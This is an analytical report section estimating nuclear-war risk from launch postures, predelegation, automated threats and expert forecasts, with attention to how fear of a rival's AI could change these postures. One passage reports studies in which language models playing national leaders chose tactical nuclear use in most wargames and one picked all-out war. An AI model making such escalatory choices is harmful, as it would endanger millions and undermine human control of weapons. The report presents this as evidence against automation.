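Barrett and colleagues tested two ways to make a mistaken launch less likely. One was to keep each side's missile submarines far enough from the other's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. The other, proposed by the analyst Pavel Podvig, was to take forces off alert for part of the time without letting the other side know when. The table shows the median annual probability of a mistaken launch in each case.

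| Posture | Leaders might believe an alarm at any time | Only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed for 2013 | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country keeps its submarines far away | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both keep their submarines far away | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| One country is off alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both are off alert half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Reversing these comparisons shows how much tighter postures would raise the risk. If both countries had kept their submarines away and then brought them back, the risk would rise about threefold, or tenfold if leaders would believe an alarm only in a crisis. If both had been off alert half the time and returned to full alert, the risk would roughly double, and if only one did, it would rise by about a third. Barrett and colleagues rounded to one significant figure, so these multipliers are approximate.

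Submarines matter so much because a missile fired from near the Russian coast leaves Russia almost no time to decide whether to launch. Nearly every minor alarm that looked like such a missile would still be unexplained when that time ran out, compared with one in 100 alarms that looked like missiles from the American mainland.

A posture change can therefore raise the risk that the other side makes a mistake. If Russia feared that American AI could find its submarines in the open ocean, and moved some of them close to the American coast to make sure they could launch their missiles, American leaders would have less warning of an attack. A calculation based only on Russian launch procedures would leave out this added risk.

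In the alert test, the chance of a mistaken launch by one country is proportional to the share of time its forces are on alert, because Barrett and colleagues assume that forces off alert never launch on a false alarm. A country that goes from being on alert half the time to all the time therefore doubles its own contribution to the risk. For a country that has kept nearly all its warheads in storage, as China has, that contribution starts near zero, so the effect of a new posture has to be expressed as an added rate of mistaken launches rather than a multiplier.

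### What launch on warning adds

Barrett and colleagues also estimate that launch on warning gives leaders about five more minutes to decide than launch under attack. For Russian leaders facing missiles from the American mainland, the most likely decision time is 16 minutes under launch on warning and 11 under launch under attack. For American leaders, the figures are about 20 and 15 minutes. The extra time reduces the chance that a given Russian alarm remains unresolved from 4.3 to 1.0 per cent. But launch on warning also counts alarms that the stricter rule would exclude.

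Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries already use launch on warning in crises and launch under attack the rest of the time. Their model doesn't cover a state that adopts launch on warning all year out of fear, but its numbers allow a rough estimate of the effect. In calm times, the model counts only serious alarms, which occur 0.86 times a year according to NORAD's figures. Counting unexplained minor alarms too would add 1.5 a year at 16 minutes of decision time. The total would rise to 2.3, a multiplier of 2.7 for calm times, provided that officers and leaders treated both kinds of alarm alike.

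The multiplier is higher for a state that fears submarines close to its coast. If one minor alarm in ten looked like a missile from such a submarine, and leaders had no time to check it, the multiplier would be about 19. I doubt it would stay that high for long, because officers who saw a dozen such alarms a year would learn to discount them. A multiplier of about 3 is a reasonable central figure for a state facing mainly distant missiles.

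This is far below the 20,000 that Marsh's figures imply. She compared one false alarm with two unrelated ones happening together. Barrett and colleagues start from serious alarms that occurred under the stricter rule, some caused by faults unrelated to sensors, and then account for the people who rejected them.

Fear could also make leaders more likely to believe an alarm. In the model, the average chance that a leader launches rises from one in three in calm times to one in two in a crisis. If fear of a disarming attack kept leaders permanently in a crisis state of mind, that alone would multiply the calm-time risk by 1.5.

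### Delegated launch

Barrett's RAND paper has a separate fault tree for Perimeter, the Soviet-built system that can pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker. A mistaken launch happens only if the system is on, there is an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow, links to the leadership fail at about the same time, and the officer goes ahead with the launch. Barrett gives no probabilities, but he reports that about eight asteroids a year explode in the atmosphere with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT, and such an explosion could be mistaken for a nuclear one.

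The area within 100 kilometres of Moscow covers about 1/16,000 of the Earth's surface, so an explosion of that size should occur there about once in 2,000 years. If Russia switched Perimeter on only in crises, which take up 0.16 per cent of the time, such an explosion would occur while the system was on about once in 1.3 million years, even before allowing for the failed links and the officer. If Russia left the system on permanently, the interval would be 2,000 years. Leaving it on would therefore multiply the risk from asteroids by about 600, but the added risk would still be small.

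The same multiplier would apply to any other false trigger that doesn't depend on a crisis, such as a terrorist bomb. Cyber attacks are harder to treat this way because they are more likely in a crisis and could cut the links to the leadership just when an explosion would be most alarming.

### A third state on launch on warning

The model covers only the United States and Russia, but its arithmetic extends to China or any other state that adopts the same posture, because mean rates can be added, though medians can't. In the version with a 2 per cent mean, calm periods and crises each contribute about 1 percentage point, half of it from each country. If a third state had warning systems, procedures and leaders like those of the other two, a similar mean rate could be added for it.

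If a state that planned to launch on warning at all times had crises with one rival as often as the United States and Russia do with each other, it would add 1 percentage point to the annual probability, half from calm times and half from crises. The total would rise from 2 to 3 per cent. With two such rivals, it would add 1.5 points, raising the total to 3.5 per cent. If it planned to launch on warning only in crises, it would add 0.5 points with one rival and 1 point with two.

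These percentages are no more reliable than the 2 per cent figure they depend on, but the proportions between them are more robust. They suggest that a new state adopting launch on warning would matter about as much as a large change in posture by a state that already has it. The percentages also leave out how China's posture affects the other two states. While China stores its warheads away from its missiles, an American officer has a good reason to doubt a sudden warning of a Chinese attack. Once Chinese missiles can launch within minutes, that reason is gone and some false alarms become more believable.

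### Testing the model

The estimates depend heavily on the assumed chance that a leader would launch in response to a false alarm. The assumed values, one in three in calm times and one in two in a crisis, come from having almost no cases rather than from any study of how leaders behave. If the true chance were 5 per cent in both, the mean would fall from 2 per cent a year to about 0.25 per cent. The posture multipliers would hardly change, because the chance of launch appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The multiplier for fear itself could be much larger, because fear can at most triple a chance that starts at one in three but could multiply a 5 per cent chance many times over.

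The number of serious alarms has little effect on the estimate for calm times, although it is an input to the fault tree. Suppose a country has two serious alarms a year, or 74 over the 37 years that Barrett and colleagues use, and officers pass none of them to the head of state. The average chance that they pass on the next one is then 1/76, and multiplying by two gives 0.026 such events a year. With one alarm a year, the chance is 1/39, and the result is also 0.026. The number of alarms almost cancels out, so the estimate reflects little more than the rule that something unseen in 37 years happens less than once in 37 years.

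Barrett and colleagues noticed part of this effect when they varied the alarm rate and found that the risk did not fall in proportion. The effect doesn't undermine the multipliers, because a change in posture now adds alarms without changing the past record. However, better alarm data would do little to reduce uncertainty about the risk in calm times.

The formula also appears to count no alarm as having reached a head of state, although Barrett and colleagues classify the Norwegian rocket alarm as one that did. Counting it would roughly double the estimate for calm times. For a state with a new warning system and no record, the formula gives a one in two chance that officers pass on a serious alarm and a one in two chance that the leader then launches. At 0.86 serious alarms a year, this implies about 0.2 mistaken launches a year, which is implausibly high. A third state's risk is better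 estimated from the American and Russian record, with an allowance for inexperience.

Barrett and colleagues also assume that alarms are independent of one another and of crises. In a crisis, both sides fly more aircraft, move more missiles and watch their warning systems more anxiously, so alarms would probably be more frequent when they are most dangerous. An opponent might also cause alarms on purpose. The assumption about how long alarms last is untested too. If a few alarms are much harder to explain than the rest, more alarms would outlast the decision time than exp(−w/y) implies, and extra minutes to decide would help less.

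As a rough check, the United States and Russia have gone about 50 years with roughly the present systems and no mistaken launch. The chance of this would be 3 per cent if the annual rate were 7 per cent, the top of the 90 per cent interval. It would be 37 per cent at an annual rate of 2 per cent, 64 per cent at the median of 0.9 per cent, and 99 per cent at the bottom of the interval. The record is strong evidence against the highest rates but doesn't help distinguish between the middle and the bottom of the interval.

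Barrett and colleagues ran a similar test. Because 37 years had passed without a launch, they would have rejected a mean estimate above 8 per cent a year at the 95 per cent confidence level. Their own estimate was well below that, but they concede that many readers would find the limit too high for the test to be useful. By 2026 the limit has fallen to about 6 per cent, slightly below the top of their interval.

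Barrett and colleagues also compared their median with Hellman's estimate that deterrence between the two countries fails at a rate of about 1 per cent a year. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hellman's figure covers every route to nuclear war. If both estimates were right, deliberate use would add almost nothing to the risk. The estimates are also not independent, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman.

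They generally reply to such criticism that the model should produce ranges and show which factors matter, and that readers should give less weight to its particular values. They accept that some inputs are probably too high, including the chance of a crisis, an estimate based mostly on the Cold War. They also note that the model omits many ways a warning system could fail, so the total might be too low. They hoped others would replace individual assumptions as data became available. By the time of his RAND paper, Barrett thought events in Ukraine had made a conventional war near Russia more likely, which weakens the case for a lower crisis rate.

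*Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* is more sceptical of this kind of modelling. It holds that judgements of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty, and that analysts often don't know whether a proposed measure would raise or lower the overall risk. This second problem affects the posture tests, because the fault tree includes no enemy who might attack a force that is off alert, so lowering alert always reduces the danger. Barrett and colleagues warned that a country might launch a surprise attack with submarines it was expected to keep away, and that one side might learn to detect when the other was off alert. The multipliers here apply only to mistaken launches, and any deterrent gain from high alert has to be set against them.

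## Deterrence theory and experiments on deliberate and unauthorised use

Governments keep nuclear forces on high alert mainly to deter attack. The false-alarm models leave out this benefit and the risk that officers launch without permission. A posture change can affect the risks of both deliberate and unauthorised use, sometimes in the opposite direction from its effect on the risk from false alarms.

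Baum and colleagues write the total annual rate of nuclear war as the sum of two products:

total rate = (rate of serious threats × chance that a threat leads to a first strike) + (rate of false beliefs of attack × chance that such a belief leads to a launch)

The false-alarm models estimate the second product. The first covers wars and crises that end in nuclear use, whether leaders escalate deliberately or inadvertently. Unauthorised use can lead to war in either way. A government hit by a rogue officer's missile may treat it as an act of war, or may wrongly believe that the officer's leaders ordered it.

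Hellman's model of a repeat of the Cuban missile crisis gives a rough starting figure for the first product. He estimated from history that events capable of starting such a crisis occur at a rate of 0.06 a year and that a third of them become crises. He thought that 10 to 50 per cent of those crises would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon. Multiplying these gives 0.002 to 0.01 a year for the United States and Russia. This range includes mistaken launches during crises, so it is somewhat too high for deliberate use in that scenario alone. It also depends on only three initiating events, and Baum and colleagues point out that there could easily have been one or five.

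### Inclination and threshold

Baum and colleagues describe the decision to use nuclear weapons with two quantities. Inclination is how much a leader wants to launch at a given moment. The threshold is how much he has to want it before he acts. Nuclear war begins when inclination crosses the threshold. Outsiders know neither quantity, so each has a probability distribution, and the chance of nuclear use at any moment is

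P(use) = P(inclination > threshold)

A leader's inclination to use nuclear weapons rises mainly with tension between states. It can also rise on one side only, when a leader sees a threat that his rival doesn't know it is making. Fear of a rival's AI could easily have this effect, since the rival may know that its tracking software barely works and not realise that it seems threatening. The threshold for nuclear use depends on the leader's attitude to nuclear weapons, the strength of the norm against using them, and the available weapons. Low-yield nuclear weapons may lower the threshold, and conventional weapons that can destroy the same targets may raise it.

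Baum and colleagues put no numbers on these curves, but an invented example shows how they behave. Suppose the gap between inclination and threshold follows a normal distribution, and leaders cross the threshold in one severe crisis in ten. If fear moves average inclination a quarter of a standard deviation closer to the threshold, the chance rises from 10 to 15 per cent, a multiplier of 1.5. In a minor dispute with a starting chance of one in 1,000, the same shift multiplies the chance by 2.3 but adds only about one in 800. Most of the added danger therefore comes from severe crises.

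Uncertainty about a rival's AI can raise the risk as much as fear of it. If the average gap in the example stays the same but its spread grows by a quarter, the chance again rises from 10 to 15 per cent. A leader who can't tell what a rival's AI can do may overestimate or underestimate the danger, and the overestimates push him over the threshold.

A conventional war can also unintentionally increase leaders' inclination to use nuclear weapons. The political scientist Barry Posen argued that in a war between NATO and the Soviet Union, NATO's anti-submarine forces in the Norwegian and Barents Seas might have endangered Soviet nuclear forces based nearby. Soviet leaders might then have wanted to use those forces before losing them. Making weapons harder to destroy reduces this pressure, while only making them quicker to fire gives leaders a way to act on it.

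### High alert and launch on warning

The argument for launch on warning is that it removes the enemy's gain from striking first. Suppose a leader in a crisis believes that the enemy will attack with probability q. If he waits and the enemy attacks, his country suffers loss L. If he strikes first, the enemy fires back whatever survives, and his country suffers a smaller loss, S. Counting only these losses, striking first looks better when

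q × L > S, or q > S/L

Suppose the enemy has 100 warheads, a surprise attack would destroy 80 of them, and losses are proportional to the number that land. S/L, the ratio of losses after striking first to losses after being struck first, is then 0.2, so a leader who thinks an enemy attack is more than 20 per cent likely has a reason to strike first. If the enemy can launch 90 warheads before the attack arrives, S/L rises to 0.9. If both sides can launch on warning, neither gains much by striking first.

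The argument against high alert is that it raises q. Missiles that can be launched quickly in reply can also be used in a first strike, and a rival watching by satellite can't tell which its enemy intends. In the example, q would have to rise from under 20 per cent to over 90 per cent to cancel the benefit, which seems unlikely. But the example may make launch on warning look better than it is, because it assumes that losing 90 cities is four and a half times as bad as losing 20. If losing 20 is already unthinkable, S/L is close to 1 even without high alert, and launch on warning adds almost nothing to deterrence. The Union of Concerned Scientists' claim that high alert brings no appreciable benefit makes most sense on this view. Planners who believe in damage limitation will see a larger benefit.

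Raising the alert level during a crisis is more dangerous than keeping it high all along. While crews are loading warheads onto missiles, the rival knows that S/L will soon rise from 0.2 to 0.9, so if it expects war, it has a reason to attack before they finish. China faces this problem because it keeps its warheads in storage. A permanent move to high alert would remove the problem but increase exposure to false alarms in ordinary times.

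Fear of AI-assisted hacking weakens the case for launch on warning, since the posture deters only if the rival expects the launch order to get through. If the rival thinks it can delay the order until its warheads land, the figure in the example falls back to 0.2. A war game suggests that such an opportunity might tempt some leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a study by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer (2023), who ran crisis games with military officers, officials and academics from several parts of the world. Many players who could exploit a weakness in the opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. Some might have launched without it, so these figures don't measure the exploit's effect. They do suggest that protecting the command network would do more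 against this kind of attack than shortening the launch procedure.

States have raised their nuclear alert levels a few times, and none of these cases led to war. In 1983, the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer. Soviet analysts had built a computer program, VRYAN, to estimate the risk of an American first strike, but they fed it mainly data that confirmed their suspicions, so it made their fear look better founded than it was. Critics of high alert describe a similar mechanism, in which one side's preparations raise the other side's estimate of q.

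Leaders have also raised alert levels as a threat. The National Security Archive's *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* describes a secret operation in October 1969, linked to the Vietnam negotiations, in which American nuclear bombers spent nearly three weeks on higher alert. A state that acquired quick-firing forces out of fear of AI might use them to make similar threats in later disputes, including ones unrelated to AI.

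### Larger arsenals

More weapons make a disarming attack harder. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each missile, tripling a force of 100 missiles raises the expected number of survivors from five to 15, unless the missiles share a weakness that AI can exploit. Unlike launch on warning, a larger force also lets leaders wait.

A larger arsenal could still make deliberate use more likely. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that a state with nuclear superiority will take more risks in a crisis because it expects to suffer relatively less in a war. Schwartz and Horowitz note that other scholars question the evidence for this. At first, Kroenig's argument barely applies to a small state that builds up only to secure its second strike, because that state is far from superiority. It applies more if the state keeps building after its second strike is safe, or adds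 low-yield weapons that lower the threshold for nuclear use. The new missiles may also threaten the rival's forces and lead it to build more. The first state may then lose its gain in security, while both sides keep larger arsenals.

More weapons also mean more chances of an accident or theft. According to Baum and colleagues, no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, though several incidents may have come close. If the world's arsenals have averaged 30,000 weapons over 70 years, an assumption made only for this estimate, there have been about 2 million weapon-years without an accidental nuclear explosion. This implies a rough upper limit of 1.4 explosions per million weapon-years at the 95 per cent confidence level. If China added 400 warheads, the expected number of accidental explosions would rise by less than 0.0006 a year. The true figure is probably much lower, since the record includes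 early weapons with poorer safety devices. But the record is weak evidence of how a new operator would manage while learning to keep hundreds of warheads on missiles instead of in storage.

Inspections can miss such dangers. According to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), a BOMARC anti-aircraft missile site in New Jersey passed a nuclear safety and security inspection on 3 June 1960. Four days later, a helium tank burst and started a fire that engulfed one of the missiles. A response team found no radiation beyond the site.

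The extra risk of theft is harder to bound. Baum and colleagues cite Matthew Bunn's illustrative annual probability of 0.034 for nuclear terrorism, which he offered as one reasonable estimate among several. That figure includes the risk from weapons that terrorists build themselves, which doesn't depend on the size of any state's arsenal. A state that moved warheads from a few guarded stores to launchers in the field would give thieves and rebellious soldiers more opportunities, even if it built no new warheads.

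A single unauthorised explosion could also lead to war. Baum and colleagues think that a victim would be especially inclined to retaliate if a hostile state's own soldiers had fired the weapon, because more launches might follow and the victim couldn't be sure that state's government still controlled its arsenal. An accidental explosion on foreign soil would be easier to mistake for an attack than one in the country that owns the weapon.

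### Predelegation in the Cold War

The best-documented case of predelegation is American practice in the 1950s and 1960s, which was driven by fear of a surprise attack. In 1955, a panel under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned President Eisenhower that the military would have no time to ask permission when Soviet bombers approached. In April 1956, Eisenhower authorised officers to fire nuclear anti-aircraft weapons in certain emergencies without asking him. By 1961, according to the historian Christopher Bright, these weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American arsenal.

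Eisenhower later extended the idea to attacks on American forces and territory. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr 2001) describes instructions that allowed senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if there was no time to consult the president or no way to reach him. The instructions covered a nuclear attack on the United States, missiles fired from a submarine, and major assaults on large American forces abroad. The authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or someone acting for him.

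Eisenhower tried to limit the danger of delegating authority to use nuclear weapons. He tightened the wording so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and he insisted that only six or seven top commanders read the instructions. He said that giving such authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that the need for speed might require more delegation. The President and the Bomb's web page *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* describes a February 1957 draft under which commanders could use only as many weapons as necessary and had to report to the president at once. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* contains instructions requiring the Atlantic commander to confirm by a set procedure that a nuclear attack on the United States had really happened, and to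 warn his bomber crews that he might recall them. Missiles cannot be recalled, so a state that gave missile commanders similar authority today would lose that safeguard.

These limits did not hold everywhere. Admiral Harry Felt, the commander in the Pacific, lost contact with Washington for part of every day because communications regularly failed. He passed his authority down to the next level of command, for use when those officers lost contact with him. This shows how the danger can grow. If N officers hold authority, each is out of contact for a fraction f of the time, and each would launch wrongly at an annual rate r while out of contact, then

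added rate = N × f × r

If seven commanders with authority to launch are each out of contact for one hour a day, and they pass that authority to 30 subordinates who are each out of contact for two hours a day, the added rate of unauthorised launch rises almost ninefold, assuming it is proportional to total hours out of contact. The numbers of hours and subordinates are invented. Nobody knows the rate of unauthorised launch per hour out of contact. American predelegation lasted about 30 years without an unauthorised launch, which rules out only total rates above about 10 per cent a year.

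Senior officials can also lose track of what they have delegated. During the Cuban missile crisis, top defence officials wanted to answer any bomber attack with conventional weapons only, but Bright found that they didn't realise how much the air defence plans relied on nuclear weapons. He suggests that the nuclear anti-aircraft weapons may have been among the most dangerous in the arsenal, because they were widespread and officers could use them without asking permission.

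Predelegation also raised the chance of deliberate use. Burr notes that, apart from mentioning missiles, the instructions for forces abroad didn't distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks. If Soviet-led forces had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with tanks and infantry, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war on his own authority. A state that feared a rapid conventional defeat by an AI-equipped enemy might adopt a similar rule. Authority limited to retaliation after a confirmed nuclear attack would add much less risk.

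A state accepts these dangers because it expects predelegation to convince an enemy that killing its leaders would be pointless. But predelegation can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, and the United States kept its wider instructions secret until the early 1980s. An air-defence general did tell a magazine in 1957 that he could fire nuclear weapons without consulting Washington, and the Pentagon then tightened its rules on discussing the subject. Secret predelegation could still reassure American leaders that retaliation would follow their deaths, but it could do little to discourage a Soviet attack on them.

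Eisenhower's advance delegation of authority to use nuclear weapons proved hard to end. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported in 1998 that presidents Kennedy and Johnson apparently continued his instructions, and that some elements of predelegation still existed, according to unnamed sources. If fear of AI leads a state to delegate this authority, the added risk may therefore remain after the fear subsides.

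### An experiment on automated threats

A state can also let a machine decide whether to launch, either to guarantee retaliation or to make a threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz tested the second purpose in three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. They first read a version in which Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces but doesn't mention nuclear weapons. They then read a version in which he threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO countries if NATO ignores the warning. Either Putin makes the launch decision himself, or an AI system will launch automatically when Russian sensors detect a NATO strike. Respondents learn that British and American intelligence has confirmed the arrangement.

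The first two experiments used members of the public, and each person read only one of the explicit threats. In the first experiment, the text said that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second experiment left this out to make any difference between the two threats harder to detect. In the third, members of Parliament read both threats in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under human control.

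| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Expected chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1 against 38.5 per cent) |
| Willingness to cross the line | Lower: 20 per cent strongly opposed it, against 10.9 per cent | No significant difference | Support about 9 points lower |
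| Expected chance of accidental use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2 against 26.3 per cent) |

Making the threat explicit also had an effect without automation. In the first experiment, the share of respondents who thought Russia likely to use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 per cent after the vague threat to 56 per cent after an explicit one. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Explicit threats also made respondents see Russia as more dangerous, increased support for higher military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automation made none of these three reactions significantly stronger. A state that makes explicit threats may therefore face a stronger rival later, whether or not the launch is automated.

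The MPs were more willing to back down from an automated threat, although they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when facing a machine, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down from one. In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), they call the effects "meaningful but modest". Like Oliver Guest, they warn that a state might only pretend to have automated its launches.

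These results are evidence of how people respond to a threat, but less direct evidence of how leaders would. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 paired experiments in which effects on elites and the public went in the same direction over 98 per cent of the time. But other studies found larger gaps on nuclear questions, and the MPs in Schwartz and Horowitz's own study differed from the public on two of the three measures. An MP answering a survey also has no allies to consult, no intelligence reports to draw on and no cities at risk. The experiments didn't test whether fear would lead anyone to automate. The 2026 article lists fear of losing the leadership as one motive for automating, and recommends a stronger second strike as the surest protection against automated threats.

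The results can still help estimate the effect on nuclear use. If NATO crosses the line with probability v, and Russia then launches with probability l, the chance of deliberate or automatic use in such a crisis is v × l. Suppose v is 50 per cent when Putin decides whether to launch and, following the MPs' answers, nine points lower when a machine does. If Putin would launch 38.5 per cent of the time, as the MPs estimated, the chance of use is 19 per cent under his control and 41 per cent under a machine that always launches. If he would launch only 5 per cent of the time, automation raises the chance from 2.5 to 41 per cent. Automation would reduce the chance of use only if he would otherwise launch more than 82 per cent of the time.

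The MPs put the chance of a launch at only 39 per cent, even though they had read that the machine was switched on. Perhaps they doubted that it would work, or expected Putin to turn it off. A real government that made the same judgement about a working machine would badly underestimate the danger of crossing the line.

A frightened state would more likely set the machine to respond to a nuclear attack, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. Rivals could then avoid triggering it by not attacking, so the multiplier in this calculation doesn't apply. The remaining dangers would be malfunction, hacking and false signals, which are closer to the mistaken and unauthorised routes to nuclear use.

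### Language models in simulated crises

A few researchers have tested how AI systems behave in simulated nuclear crises. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders in 21 games. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 per cent of its games, and one deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. Two other games reached all-out war through simulated accidents, which replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, though other features of the scenarios with deadlines may also have affected its choices. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed off only a quarter of the time. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found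 far less nuclear use when they asked eight models to choose from a list of options in 76 escalation scenarios. The models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, and nuclear use alone in under 2 per cent. When given the same prompt five times, they gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of prompts.

These results are a reason not to give a language model any authority to launch. For 24 per cent of the prompts, the model's advice switched between nuclear and non-nuclear options when the question was repeated, which makes it a poor replacement for an officer. The large difference between the two studies also suggests that test design matters a great deal. Neither study had people face the same choices, so the results can't show whether the models are more dangerous than human leaders or how people would behave when frightened.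 A state that automated retaliation might instead use fixed rules, as Perimeter did, and such a system would have different faults.

### Sign and size of the effects

Launch on warning can reduce deliberate use only by discouraging attacks meant to disarm the state that adopts it. It would not deter a losing army from using a battlefield weapon, for example. If a third (an invented share) of the 0.002 to 0.01 a year in Hellman's model came from disarming attacks, preventing all of them would lower the risk by 0.0007 to 0.003 a year. The real reduction would be smaller, because both countries already have forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. The table gives the direction of each effect and, where there is any basis for an estimate, its size.

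| Posture change | Deliberate use | Unauthorised use, including accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent high alert or launch on warning | Probably lower, by at most the share due to disarming attacks; little change if the second strike is already secure | Higher; size unknown |
| Raising alert only in a crisis | Uncertain; higher while the change is under way | Higher; size unknown |
| Larger arsenal | Lower for a state with a small, vulnerable force; uncertain once a rival responds | Higher; for accidents, below about 0.0006 a year for 400 more warheads |
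| Predelegation for retaliation only | Lower if rivals know of it, otherwise little change | Higher, roughly in proportion to the number of holders and their time out of contact |
| Predelegation that covers conventional attack | Probably higher; size unknown | Higher, in the same proportion |
| Automated retaliation | Lower if rivals believe in it; size unknown | Higher through hacking or malfunction; size unknown |
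| Automated threat against conventional attack | Higher, by a factor of two or more per crisis if the machine works | Higher; size unknown |

For most of the entries on unauthorised use, we can defend a claim about the direction of the effect but not its size. More people, machines or dispersed weapons create more ways for a launch to go wrong, but nobody has measured the rates needed to calculate the added risk. For deliberate use, even the direction is doubtful in three cases: crisis alerts, larger arsenals after a rival has responded, and any posture whose benefit depends on what the rival believes. The factor of two for automated threats is the best-supported estimate of size, but it applies only to a state that uses automation to back an act of aggression, and fear of a rival's AI would not normally lead a state to do that.

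## Forecasts by experts and superforecasters

Deterrence theory often gives the direction of an effect but rarely its size, and one way to estimate the size is to ask well-informed people. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of this kind, covering 110 specialists in nuclear policy and 41 superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project with Open Nuclear Network.

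The forecasts give a background rate of nuclear use to compare any added risk with, and a few of the questions were closely related to fear of a rival's AI. But none covered how that fear would change the risk.

### The 2024 survey

Participants estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires between March and August 2024 and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. Another 401 members of the public answered a shorter version.

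To turn a probability P over several years into an annual rate, we can invert the formula given at the start:

rate = −ln(1 − P) / years

About 20.7 years separate the first questionnaire from the start of 2045.

| Group | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts | Median as an annual rate | Middle half as an annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 0.25% | 0.05% to 1.0% |
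| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 0.05% | 0.007% to 0.11% |
| Public | 10% | 1% to 35% | 0.5% | 0.05% to 2.1% |

People with high forecasts pointed to the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology, the decline of arms control and tension between nuclear-armed states. People with low forecasts stressed that nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945 and that most leaders are rational. Some also thought that killing 10 million people would take a large exchange aimed at cities.

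Williams and colleagues also asked participants for the probability of a deliberate, an inadvertent and an accidental nuclear detonation before 2030, excluding tests, and how much each would raise or lower their forecast of a catastrophe by 2045. The definitions of the three kinds come from Barrett, Baum and Hostetler. The table gives the medians.

| Detonation before 2030 | Specialists: probability (annual rate) | Specialists: multiplier for catastrophe | Superforecasters: probability (annual rate) | Superforecasters: multiplier for catastrophe |
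|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 1.0% (0.18%) | 4 | 0.5% (0.09%) | 6.7 |
| Inadvertent | 1.3% (0.23%) | 3 | 0.1% (0.02%) | 3 |
| Accidental | 1.0% (0.18%) | 1 | 0.05% (0.01%) | 1 |

The two groups disagreed most about mistaken launches. Specialists thought them slightly more likely than deliberate use, while superforecasters thought them five times less likely. Launch on warning mainly raises the rate of mistaken launches, so a posture change that tripled that rate would raise the total risk much more on the specialists' figures than on the superforecasters'. The specialists also disagreed widely among themselves. The middle half of their forecasts for an inadvertent detonation ran from 0.1 to 10 per cent.

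The multipliers suggest that most participants expected nuclear use to stop short of catastrophe. A deliberate detonation would quadruple the specialists' probability of 10 million deaths by 2045, from 5 to 20 per cent, so they would still think it unlikely. The superforecasters' probability would rise to about 7 per cent. Hellman's range of 10 to 50 per cent for escalation from first use to full-scale war includes the specialists' figure but not the superforecasters'.

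### Events that would change the forecasts

War between nuclear-armed rivals would raise the forecasts most, apart from nuclear use itself. In the table, "fighting" means fighting that kills more than 500 people in one calendar year.

| Event before 2030 | Specialists: probability | Specialists: multiplier | Superforecasters: probability | Superforecasters: multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting between Russia and the United States | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
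| Fighting between Russia and another NATO member | 10% | 3 | 5.5% | 1.9 |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
| Fighting between China and the United States | 10% | 1.8 | 6% | 2 |
| Fighting between India and Pakistan | 20% | 1.4 | 6.5% | 1 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 | 30% | 1.2 |

These multipliers show how much participants said their forecasts would change if they learned that the event was going to happen. They include whatever else the event would reveal about the world, so they are not estimates of its causal effect. News of a war over Taiwan, for instance, would also suggest that deterrence had been weaker than people thought.

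One question was closely related to the fear of AI. Participants imagined that, in 2030, a panel of experts judged Chinese, Russian or American missile submarines significantly less reliable for retaliation than in 2024 because of better tracking. A fall of a quarter in military experts' confidence would count as significant, but a fall of 5 per cent would not. A threat that the navy had already overcome by improving its submarines would not count either. Imagining this scenario did not change the median participant's forecast of catastrophe.

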